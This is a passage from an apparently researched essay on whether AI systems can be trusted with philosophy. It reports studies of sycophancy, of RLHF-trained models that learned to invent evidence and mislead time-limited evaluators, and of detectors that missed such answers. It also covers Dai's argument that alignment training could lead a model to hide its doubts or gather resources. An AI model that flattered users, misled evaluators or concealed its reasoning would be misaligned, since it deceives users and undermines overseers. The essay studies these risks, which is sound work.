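| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21% | 11% | 68% |

Philosophers are commonly advised to argue against their first answer, but here the models did worse when they tried it. The share of pairs in which Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction both times rose from 6% to 68%. The team suggests that a model that chooses inaction early uses the remaining steps to justify that choice. Some models may also have lost track of which question they were answering, especially when they had to imagine a second version of the situation.

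One outlier, Llama 3.1 8B, lowers the average for stating a principle. This model, one of the smallest, went from choosing inaction in both versions 49% of the time to 90%. Without it, the average rate of choosing the same outcome both times would have risen from 66% to 76%, slightly better than thinking step by step (74%). Thinking step by step also led several models to intervene in both versions more often, so some of the apparent improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

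These differences fit Carlsmith's distinction between capability and disposition. Gemma 3 12B chose the same outcome in 44% of the pairs when it answered directly and in 67% when it reasoned first. The model was the same, so it could be more consistent than it was by default. But consistency is only a small part of the capability Carlsmith has in mind.

### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, is another area where Carlsmith thinks mistakes by AIs could be catastrophic, because it affects how they behave in conflicts and negotiations. Its best-known puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives a version in which a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both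 boxes. A highly accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box receive an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while people who take both receive 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about your situation, so you should take one box. Under causal decision theory, only what your act brings about counts. The $1,000,000 is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000 either way, so you should take both. As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains, Nozick found that both ways of reasoning about the problem seem valid.

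Copies of the same AI could face the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two copies each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5. Causal decision theory recommends not cooperating, because that earns a copy more points whatever the other does. But identical copies in identical situations will make the same choice, so if they follow this recommendation, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

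In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some had agreed answers, such as what a given theory recommends, and others were questions on which decision theorists disagree. More capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, and a model's attitude was fairly consistent across different types of question. Those models are long out of date, but the result still shows why such findings are hard to interpret. Better reasoning may lead models to the correct theory, or stronger models may have absorbed more of the online discussion in which people defend taking one box. Decision theorists can't tell which explanation is right by checking the models' answers, because they don't agree on which theory is correct.

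### New combinations and new kinds of question

Newcomb's problem was a new kind of question when it appeared. Evidential and causal decision theory nearly always recommend the same act in ordinary decisions, because an act is mostly evidence of what it will cause. You could watch someone make thousands of ordinary decisions and still not know which theory they followed. But the problem is familiar to current models, because philosophers have been writing about it for more than fifty years.

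Other cases are new only because they combine familiar parts in an unusual way. Suppose a man's wife conceives with sperm donated by his father. The man is then raising his own half-sibling. Few people have considered this case, but donation, consent, fatherhood and family secrets are familiar, and someone who understands them has a good basis for judging it. The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote a paper with Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and others on testing moral competence, wants researchers to test models on cases they haven't seen before. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the paper's own example involves artificial insemination and a confusing family relationship.

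A small calculation shows why a new kind of question is harder. Suppose a learner judges persuasion by adding up a score,

score = 2 × deception + 1 × pressure + *w* × simulation

and calls anything with a score of 1 or more manipulative. Each feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. The learner can judge a new mixture of deception and pressure, because past cases have taught it how much each matters. But simulation was 0 in every past case, so *w* had no effect on any score, and the data fit *w* = 0 exactly as well as *w* = 2. The blood-pressure conversations have no deception, no pressure and plenty of simulation. They are acceptable if *w* is 0 and manipulative if it is 2.

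The usual training methods would leave *w* at its starting value, which is normally close to 0. The learner would then treat simulation as harmless, although nobody had decided that it was. A language model is much more complicated and would probably draw on analogies, such as the one with profiling, but the past cases don't settle whether the resemblance matters morally.

Most experiments so far have tested easier problems than this. Rewording a post doesn't change the moral question. Reversing the default changes whether somebody acts or merely lets something happen, a distinction philosophers have discussed for centuries. The unpublished stories that Kilov and colleagues used came closer, because models had to find the relevant features of a new situation, but those features were of familiar kinds. None of these studies tested whether a model can handle a feature that no earlier case contained.

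Such a test would be hard to build, because researchers would have to think of a new kind of question and would have no agreed answer to compare with the model's. They could still check whether the model changes its answer only when a morally relevant detail changes. In May's example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but acceptable for a surprise party, and the day of the week doesn't matter. A good test varies both kinds of detail, because if it varied only the irrelevant ones, a model that ignored every detail would look perfectly stable.

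If a model's judgment of a familiar quarrel depends on where the instructions appear, it has failed one of the easier tests, and relying on its judgment of simulated persuasion would be reckless. Passing these tests is much less informative than failing them, because a model that had learned a mistaken assumption about manipulation could approve the blood-pressure conversations however they were worded, from every point of view, and whether or not the campaign had already started.

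## Can inherited errors be corrected when nobody can check the answers?

Consistency tests can miss a mistaken assumption that a model took from the literature, in which case someone has to find it another way before it can be corrected. A commenter on Dai's 2024 post about AI-drawn hands asked why this should need special effort in philosophy. The commenter suggested that models could transfer what they learn from the philosophical literature and then improve through human ratings, debates between AIs and similar methods.

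The commenter also doubted that bad but convincing philosophy is a separate problem. Training on ratings favours whatever looks good to the raters, whether that is a bad philosophical argument or a harmful economic policy. On this view, researchers should work on the general problem of rewarding AIs accurately, and philosophy would benefit along with everything else.

Dai replied that AIs will be optimized for persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad philosophical arguments designed to manipulate them. He said he was quite uncertain about many of the other questions, and that this left a lot of room for risk.

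The commenter is right that economics and philosophy have the same kind of training problem, but economists find out more about their mistakes. A government that adopts a bad policy eventually sees the effect in the unemployment figures. Carlsmith makes a similar point about forecasting. Nobody can grade a prediction about 2040 yet, but people can grade older or shorter-range predictions made in the same way. Philosophers never get this kind of feedback about ethics. They sometimes reach a consensus, but it may be wrong. A general method could therefore pass every test in checkable fields and still fail in philosophy without anybody noticing.

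### When ratings reward agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with their mistakes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on ratings can increase it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this training.) In an idealized version of the training, the probability of each reply afterwards is proportional to

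(probability before training) × e^(*β* × score)

where the score comes from a model of the raters' preferences and *β* is how strongly the training pursues it.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time, and agreeing replies always score one point more than replies that correct the user. Training raises the rate of agreement to 40% at *β* = 1 and to 65% at *β* = 2. If the model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, *β* = 2 would raise that to 0.7%. So biased ratings do the most damage where a model was undecided, as it often will be in philosophy.

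To see how common such biases are, the team tested public scoring models on factual questions about which the user was wrong. On roughly 30–40% of them, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average than corrections. When the team picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Choosing by score therefore helped on most questions, but someone who didn't know which replies were correct couldn't have told from the scores alone which questions those were.

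Shapira and colleagues discuss two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may like replies that sound supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. The second reason is the worrying one for inherited errors. The team proposes subtracting a penalty whenever a model endorses a false belief, which requires knowing that the belief is false. Nobody would think to apply the penalty to the assumption that true and relevant reasons cannot manipulate anyone.

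In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this kind of training affects the people who judge the results. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, or ten to judge a program. After the training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although hardly any more of it was correct. In one version of the question task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65%. That model had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to give consistent arguments with subtle fallacies.

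Those models are long out of date, and evaluators with more time might have caught more of the errors. But the team discovered the problem only because it had the correct answers. Developers who trained a model on ratings of philosophical memos would see approval rise but have no measure of correctness to compare it with.

### What convinces people

Current models are much better persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had paid time to prepare. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat, and the AI moved it 4.6 points further. After the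 debaters had practised against the AI, it still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to the debaters' length and speed.

The AI seems to have won mainly by making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or about 12 when limited. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners could barely tell when claims were inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up.

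These conversations were about policy, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade, so they don't show that ordinary models mislead people about philosophy. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. But raters normally judge an argument as soon as they have read it, so their verdicts would enter the training data before the effect faded. Developers could at least have raters compare arguments of equal length. The health service's rule that every statement must be true would do little to protect patients, because accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones.

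### Sycophancy without ratings

Relying less on ratings may not avoid the problem, because models pick up some sycophancy before anybody rates them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models at each stage of training. After learning from chosen examples, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on preferences between replies. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ratings may have influenced the models indirectly, because many of the chosen examples were written by other AI models that had been trained on human preferences.

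In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that models that had only been pretrained already shifted towards an answer suggested in the question, and shifted further if the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Every post-trained model gave way to such objections more often. When the objection named another answer, most of these models abandoned answers they had been sure of nearly as often as ones they had been unsure of.

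The two studies seem to conflict, because Yang and colleagues' pretrained models often gave in to objections too. But the objections in their test always proposed a different answer, and half of them came before the question, so the test measured the two habits together.

Deferring to a professor is often sensible, and we expect a model to learn to do so by imitating people. But a model that gives way to any objection is much harder to correct. If the ethics officer tells the health service's system that it has misunderstood manipulation, and it agrees, she learns nothing from its agreement, because it would have agreed even if she were wrong.

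Developers can detect sycophancy without knowing the right answer, by posing the same question as users with opposite views and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. This test would miss a false assumption that nearly everyone shares, because the model would give every user the same wrong answer. Making a model less sycophantic might also make such a mistake harder to correct, since the model would be less likely to give in to the few people who questioned it.

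### A ladder of graders

Bentham's Bulldog proposes a way to go beyond what human raters can judge. Philosophers first grade models on how well they reason, and developers use the grades to improve the models. Once a model is better at philosophy than its graders, it grades the next model, which then grades its successor. This is a form of scalable oversight, a term for methods that help people evaluate work they couldn't judge unaided.

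The ladder depends on being able to recognise philosophy better than one's own, and people often can. Many readers who could never have written Derek Parfit's books on ethics can see that he was very good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this ability might fail above some level of skill, and that skill might not lead to the truth. Perhaps the ideal Kantian and the ideal utilitarian reason equally well, in which case no improvement in grading would settle which of them is right.

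Graders are supposed to reward skill, not agreement with their own views. The exception is that they may mark down a conclusion so wrong that the reasoning must be badly flawed, such as that the Earth is flat. This exception is reasonable, but it could let an inherited error survive. A grader who is certain that true and relevant reasons cannot manipulate anyone may treat the opposite conclusion as a sign of bad reasoning.

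Even if the first philosophers have the right standard, it has to survive every step. If each of ten stages independently preserves it with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But the stages may not be independent, and a later stage may repair an earlier mistake:

| Assumption about the ten stages | Chance that the last model has the right standard |
|---|---|
| Each preserves it with probability 0.95, independently, and nobody repairs a mistake | 60% |
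| They all succeed or all fail together, with a 95% chance of success | 95% |
| The probability starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.02 at each stage | 22% |
| Each preserves it with probability 0.95, and has a 50% chance of repairing an earlier mistake | 91% |

Assuming independence is too pessimistic if the main uncertainty is whether the method works at all, because a method that works once will probably work again, or if people can compare later models with the original standard and go back when something has gone wrong. It is too optimistic if grading gets harder as models improve, or if each model learns to exploit its grader's weaknesses. Repair has a large effect in the table, but somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be repaired, and a grader that learned the wrong standard from its predecessor would have trouble noticing it.

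None of these figures accounts for the possibility that the philosophers' own standard is wrong. If the philosophers share a mistaken assumption about manipulation, even a ladder that works perfectly will pass it on to the last model. The experiments with strong students and weak teachers suggest that better models may avoid some of their graders' random errors but are less likely to avoid systematic ones.

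Errors can also pass between models when the training data look harmless. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines models trained on preferences between replies that have nothing to do with sycophancy. The researchers asked each model factual questions, then challenged its correct answers in eleven ways, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". They found that the trained model can become more likely to give in, depending on which model generated the preference data. So people who inspected a ladder's training data for bad philosophy might miss what the next model would learn from the data.

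### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, has suggested using questions that can be checked to decide which AIs to trust on questions that can't. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, developers would train several superintelligent AIs to follow different "epistemic constitutions", or general rules for reasoning. One constitution might put more weight on simple theories and another on intuitions about particular cases. Developers would test the AIs on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then ask the best performers the philosophical questions. They could also combine the views of several of the best performers, so that one constitution's peculiarities mattered less.

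This plan has an advantage over the ladder because its first step doesn't rely on anyone's philosophical judgement. An AI with a bad way of weighing evidence would make worse forecasts even if its graders liked its arguments.

How much we can infer about the winners' skill in philosophy depends on how strongly it correlates with their skill on checkable questions. Suppose developers test twenty constitutions and skill is normally distributed. The best of the twenty on checkable questions will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above average. We would expect that constitution to be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in philosophy if the correlation is 0.8, but only about 0.4 if it is 0.2.

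Some differences between constitutions may not affect checkable questions. Two AIs could reason identically about physics and forecasting, even if one gives up a moral principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition and the other keeps the principle. They would tie in every competition but might disagree about the blood-pressure conversations. Bentham's Bulldog recognises this problem but hopes that training a superintelligence would also produce fairly accurate intuitions, free of common human biases such as neglecting how large a problem is.

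Shulman himself has a broader reason for optimism. He thinks aligned AI could run the self-correcting processes of science and prediction markets with far fewer resources, and apply them to every kind of question, including philosophy. AIs could check one another for consistency, cross-examine one another and test themselves with forecasts. If people can get these methods to work, he expects strong convergence on the answers.

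Dai objects that philosophy and science may not share a method, and he wants a reasonably detailed write-up of the plan before he gives it much weight. When someone pointed out that he is good at both philosophy and technical work, he replied that cryptography is full of highly intelligent, careful people, most of whom don't seem to him to be particularly good philosophers. He suspects that philosophy also takes good philosophical intuitions, though he has little idea what those consist of.

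Cryptographers are weak evidence for this, since most of them have never tried to become philosophers. In the tests on philosophical critiques, more capable models judged better, which gives Shulman some support, but long reasoning made little difference, which gives Dai some. Both results come from comparing models with human raters, so neither shows whether skill on checkable questions helps a model find errors that the raters share, which Shulman's plan would need it to do.

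### Debate between models

In a debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a human or a weaker AI decides which is right. Proponents hope that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument can still recognise it when an opponent points it out. Debate could help correct an inherited error because one side has to look for objections to whatever most people believe. A debater that has to argue that the blood-pressure conversations manipulate patients may raise the point about simulation, even though a model giving ordinary advice would not.

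There is some evidence that debate helps human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The paper also reports an improvement on related topics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but chance could easily explain it. Results for AI judges varied. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be chance. (Both models have successors.)

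In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after advice from a single AI, even when they started with strong beliefs. This is encouraging, because a judge who shares an inherited error also has a strong prior belief. But the debaters could cite evidence about COVID-19.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debates can supply accurate training rewards, but it too uses only questions with verifiable answers. Its review of earlier work suggests that debate helps more when the debaters can show the judge evidence from a hidden text than it does in mathematics, coding and logic. Philosophy is more like those subjects, because everybody in the argument about the health service can already see the facts of the case, and they disagree about what follows from them.

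*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) is one of the few experiments on questions without known answers. The researchers recorded what the models believed about a set of subjective questions, then had them debate. The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. A judge's verdict might therefore mostly reflect the debaters' beliefs. If both debaters had learned the same mistaken assumption, the one assigned to defend it would have an advantage.

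### Agreement between models

Bentham's Bulldog suggests building several ladders, or using several different methods, and trusting the results where they agree. The reasoning is that models tracking the truth should reach the same answers, while there are many ways to be wrong.

But models trained on the same texts or with similar post-training can also make the same mistakes. Their agreement would be much stronger evidence if the developers had deliberately made the models different, for example by training them on different philosophical traditions and having people from those traditions grade them. If models trained on Confucian, Islamic and analytic philosophy all came to reject an assumption that most of their sources accepted, a shared mistake in the sources couldn't explain it, though a mistake in how all the developers carried out the training still could.

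Disagreement between models is easier to use than agreement, because it shows that at least one model is wrong. The simplest use of several ladders may therefore be to find questions on which the health service should wait, rather than to certify the answers on which the models agree.

### Carlsmith's programme

Carlsmith doesn't rely on one mechanism. He lists several lines of work that developers could start now:

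- **Examples.** Collect philosophical reasoning by the best human philosophers, especially from people extending a concept to a new case in the middle of a real decision. Most academic papers argue about theories instead.
- **Related skills.** Train models in logic, forecasting, law and literature, which develop abilities that philosophy also uses.
- **Evaluation.** Have the best human judges grade the models' reasoning, then use AI assistance to judge reasoning that no human could judge alone.
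- **Experiments on generalization.** Let models reflect on their own ethical principles, and perhaps modify themselves in a secure setting, and study where they end up.
- **Transparency.** Look inside models to find out whether they reason in ways people trust.

AI systems would help with all of this. Better examples are probably the easiest place to start. A record of an ethics officer working out what to say about simulated patients would teach a model more about the health service's problem than another article on the definition of manipulation. But the officer may share the usual assumption, and a thousand records like hers would not reveal it.

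The experiments on generalization could show where further reflection departs from the literature. For example, a model given plenty of time to reflect might begin to doubt that true reasons can never manipulate anyone. Developers would still have to decide whether that doubt was justified. Carlsmith's standard is what humans would endorse on reflection, so one approach would be to show people the model's argument and give them time to think about it. That brings back the persuasion problem, because a model good enough to find a mistake in the literature might also be good enough to convince people of its own mistakes.

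Transparency might seem to avoid this problem, because it doesn't rely on the model's arguments. In research on sycophancy, Yang and colleagues compared models' internal activity as they processed answers that agreed and disagreed with a user, and found a pattern associated with agreement. Weakening that pattern in one model, OLMo 3, reduced its average sycophancy score on 20 test prompts from 27 to 16 out of 100. To find the pattern, the researchers only needed to know which answer matched the user's opinion, not which was correct.

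To find a pattern for bad philosophy in the same way, researchers would need pairs of arguments that somebody had labelled sound and unsound. If the labellers shared an error, they would mislabel the arguments it affected. Detection can fail even when researchers know the answers. Wen and colleagues tested a method that had been almost perfect at identifying when a deliberately sabotaged model was writing flawed programs. It did no better than chance at identifying misleading answers that had emerged from ordinary training.

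Researchers could still use transparency to check whether a model acts on the philosophy it writes, a narrower question that matters to Carlsmith. If they found that the health service's system internally followed a cruder rule, they would have caught a failure of disposition without having to decide what manipulation is.

### Could alignment training make philosophy worse?

All of these proposals assume that training a model to be safe won't also make it a worse philosopher. Dai has argued that it might. Nobody knows what values ultimately are, so a competent philosopher should leave open the possibility that an AI shouldn't simply do what humans want. For example, there might be objective moral facts that conflict with human wishes. An AI that is completely certain it should follow humans has ruled out that possibility without good grounds.

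Training that rewards this certainty could penalize any reasoning that leads to doubt. Dai describes several possible results. The model might adopt a strong form of moral anti-realism, the view that there are no objective moral facts, because that view fits most easily with following humans. It might profess uncertainty about ethics in general but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might recognise the conflict and hide its doubts. He sees a similar conflict in training an AI to accept correction from people who understand philosophy less well than it does.

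One step in the argument seems too quick, because an AI can follow instructions without being certain that following them is right, much as a civil servant can carry out a policy while doubting the moral theory behind it. Uncertainty may even be a reason to follow instructions, since an AI that isn't sure what is right has less reason to override everyone else. Dai thinks that a competent and morally uncertain agent would instead gather resources and keep its options open until it had solved moral philosophy. Which response is better is itself a philosophical question, and he worries that training would fix the model's answer before the model had considered the arguments.

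One reply to Dai suggests dividing the work among several AI systems. One could do philosophical research without using its conclusions to guide its own behaviour, another could plan on behalf of people, and others could just follow instructions. This would reduce the pressure on the philosophical system to reach convenient conclusions. But its developers would still have to train it somehow, and people would have to decide which of its conclusions the planning system should use.

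Nobody seems to have tested Dai's claim directly. Post-training can distort moral judgement, as it did when chatbot training gave a version of Llama 3.1 its bias towards inaction. Yang and colleagues found an effect on philosophical topics too. In Tülu 3, one of their models, preference training increased the tendency to agree with users' stated opinions by 7.2 percentage points. The increase was mainly on philosophical topics, where earlier training on chosen examples had had little effect. In OLMo 3, however, the largest increase came from a later stage of training with checked rewards, so preference ratings aren't the only possible cause. Neither result concerns what a model believes about its own values.

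Researchers could test Dai's claim directly by comparing versions of a model from before and after alignment training. They could give both versions the same argument twice, once about whether a fictional robot should always obey its owners and once about whether the model itself should always obey its developers. It would be evidence for the claim if the earlier version treated the two cases alike and the later version judged the argument sound only for the robot, unless some relevant difference between the cases explained the change.

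## What would an explicit account of philosophical method add?

Whoever ran that comparison would have to decide whether some difference between the robot and the model was relevant. Most ways of correcting a model also end with somebody judging philosophy without a stated method for judging it, and Dai wants people to work out that method.

### What Dai is hoping for

One commenter under *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* didn't see how anyone could know they had "solved" metaphilosophy. Dai answered that his goal is to understand philosophy as well as people understand mathematics and science. He wants to know what people are doing, or should be doing, when they do philosophy. That understanding wouldn't have to be complete, since he thinks there are still problems with formalizing how scientists learn from experience.

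The phrase "what they should be doing" matters because a perfect description of how philosophers reason would include their mistakes, so it would be no better than imitation at correcting them. Only an account of how they ought to reason could show that the literature on manipulation had gone wrong.

Dai's argument for working on metaphilosophy is partly historical. Philosophy is very slow, so it makes sense to use it to find faster methods. Philosophers worked out how to do science instead of settling scientific questions one at a time, and they did something similar with logic and decision theory. Metaphilosophy would apply the same strategy to philosophy itself. These precedents support the strategy less than they seem to, because the questions that remain in philosophy may be the ones that neither experiments nor proofs can settle.

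An explicit account of philosophical method could be informal. One proposal from online discussions of metaphilosophy requires only "serviceable explicitly understood methods". Historians arguably have such methods, although no program can check their work.

If people understood philosophical method as well as they understand mathematics, the main benefit would be better grounds for trusting philosophical conclusions, just as the rule for checking proofs gives them grounds for trusting theorems. It would also help them correct mistakes by showing which step or assumption was at fault. It would help much less with producing new philosophy unless the method was understood in enough detail to run as an algorithm.

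Forethought's June 2026 interview with Dai covered whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will inevitably lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. It also covered "illegible problems", extremely important problems that almost nobody has noticed. Both topics concern assurance, because a lag is most dangerous when people can't measure it, and raters can't penalize mistakes about a problem they have never thought of.

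### What a formal check adds in mathematics

Mathematicians can combine a model that has learned to produce arguments with an explicit standard for judging them. The model writes a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules. This lets mathematicians verify the proof without having to trust the model or know how it produced the proof.

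On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 216 main results lack a Lean proof. OpenAI acknowledged that some results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

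A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts used. OpenAI revised fourteen others. A faithful Lean proof would have exposed the sign error, because Lean's kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow. Philosophers who build on one another's conclusions can spread a mistake in the same way, but they have no equivalent of the kernel to check each step.

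A formal check also makes the author and the style less important. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the manuscripts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. If a manuscript has a faithful Lean proof, his reaction to the writing doesn't affect whether we should believe the result. A reader who gives up on a difficult piece of AI-written philosophy has no such check to use instead.

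Lean doesn't measure whether a result is worth knowing. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant. Only one had a formal proof. Lean also doesn't check that the code matches the written argument. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Even so, the Lean proof doesn't verify the argument in the paper.

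### A contradiction in Gödel's argument for God

Philosophers have put a few of their own arguments through this process. The best-known example is an argument for the existence of God that the logician Kurt Gödel wrote down in 1970. It uses an undefined notion of a "positive" property. In a version by the logician Dana Scott, the premises are roughly these:

1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
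2. If a positive property necessarily entails another property, that property is positive too.
3. Being Godlike, which means having every positive property, is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The first two premises imply that every positive property could have an instance. If a positive property couldn't have one, it would entail every property, because there could be no counterexample, and then every property and its negation would be positive. So a Godlike being is possible. Necessary existence is positive, so such a being would have it, which means that if it existed at all, it would exist necessarily. In the logic the argument uses, anything possibly necessary is true, so a Godlike being exists.

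Necessary existence depends on the notion of an essence. A thing exists necessarily if each of its essences must have an instance. Gödel defined an essence of a thing as a property that necessarily entails all of the thing's properties. Scott added that the thing must also have the essence itself. Without his addition, the premises contradict one another:

1. Nothing could be different from itself, so being different from itself is a property without possible instances.
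2. A property without possible instances entails every property. By Gödel's definition, being different from itself is therefore an essence of everything.
3. That essence can't have an instance, so nothing exists necessarily.
4. Necessary existence is therefore another property without possible instances, yet the fifth premise makes it positive.
5. Because it entails every property, the second premise makes every property positive, including the negation of each. The first premise rules this out.

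Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed the contradiction from the early 1970s until 2013, when the theorem prover Leo-II detected it. They then took a long time to understand the prover's output and turn it into an argument people could follow. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) report in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* that Leo-II found the crucial property, being different from itself, by blind guessing.

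This corrects an inherited error without a philosophical judge, which human ratings and debates between models can't do. But Scott had repaired the definition some forty years earlier, because the extra clause seemed natural to him. So the example also supports trusting educated philosophical judgement, which had fixed the problem before anybody could say what it was.

### What the programs checked and what they didn't

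*Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller, 2022) reports that theorem provers confirmed that each step in Scott's version of the argument follows, and identified which premises each step needs. Another program showed that the premises don't contradict one another by finding a mathematical structure in which they are all true. The provers also confirmed that the premises imply "modal collapse", the claim that whatever is true is necessarily true, so anyone who thinks that some things could have gone differently has to reject at least one premise.

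None of these results bears on whether necessary existence is a positive property, or whether "positive" means anything definite. Benzmüller (2026) illustrates this in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*. If you replace the premises with corresponding ones about properties that are not positive, you can derive the necessary existence of an Evil-like being, and the kernel accepts that proof too.

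The programs didn't check that the formulas express what Gödel meant, either. Scott assumed that being Godlike is positive. Gödel instead assumed that any combination of positive properties is positive, and added that this covered "any number of summands". Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, took this phrase literally, so that it includes combining one property, or none at all. Benzmüller found that if you allow those cases, the possibility of a Godlike being follows from this premise and the "not both" half of the first premise. He thinks this is arguably more than Gödel intended. A person had to notice that, since the kernel has no access to Gödel's intentions.

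The 2026 work also shows how imitation and formal checking can be combined. Benzmüller produced the Lean proofs with Claude's help, but he doesn't rely on Claude being right. Lean's kernel checked every proof, and a program confirmed that all 548 statements it compared matched those in the 2025 version. He then gave 294 of the theorems to conventional theorem provers, which search by rule and don't imitate philosophers. Together they proved 232 within a minute each. So once people have supplied the premises and the claims to prove, machines can supply much of the reasoning in between.

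Kirchner and colleagues mention two similar successes. Provers found a mistake in a published exercise about Plato's theory of Forms, and showed that a reconstruction of Anselm's argument for God needed only one of its three premises. Computer analysis also revealed a threatened paradox in Zalta's own theory of abstract objects, which he then revised. All of these philosophers had already written their arguments in symbols or something close to them, which hardly anybody does when writing about manipulation.

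### Translating ordinary arguments into logic

As *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) notes, arguments in ordinary language don't come with an explicit list of premises or a formal conclusion, so somebody has to extract them. Language models can now do some of this work. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026), a model lists the premises of a debate argument, including the unstated ones, and translates them into logic. A program then checks whether the conclusion follows and removes premises the argument doesn't need.

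Suppose the health service does this with a memo that reads, "The blood-pressure conversations use only true and relevant reasons, so they don't manipulate patients." The conclusion doesn't follow until the model adds the missing premise, that nobody can manipulate people using only true and relevant reasons. The checker then accepts the argument. Somebody later limits the premise to persuaders who haven't simulated the listener, because people have only had experience with that kind. The checker now rejects the argument, since the health service's system does simulate patients.

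The memo therefore depends on extending the assumption to a kind of persuasion that was not considered when the assumption was made. The checker can't determine whether the extension is justified. But because the assumption is now written down, the ethics officer can question it even if the model and its raters all believe it. Writing it down won't help if she believes it so firmly that she doesn't think to question it.

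Reconstruction can also make bad arguments look better. *ReviewScore* (2025) describes a system that rebuilds the arguments in peer reviews so that each one is valid. The easiest way to make any argument valid is to add the premise "if all this is true, then so is the conclusion", but validity gained this way shows very little about the quality of the original argument. *ReviewScore* therefore has people judge whether a reconstruction is faithful to the original.

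*LogicSkills* (2026) tested how accurately models translate English into logical symbols, using 300 problems. OpenAI's o3 was right 94% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 79%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76% and GPT-4o 72%. If a memo contained twenty sentences as difficult as those problems, and errors were independent, a translator with 94% accuracy would get the whole memo right only about 29% of the time (0.94²⁰). At 99% accuracy, it would do so 82% of the time.

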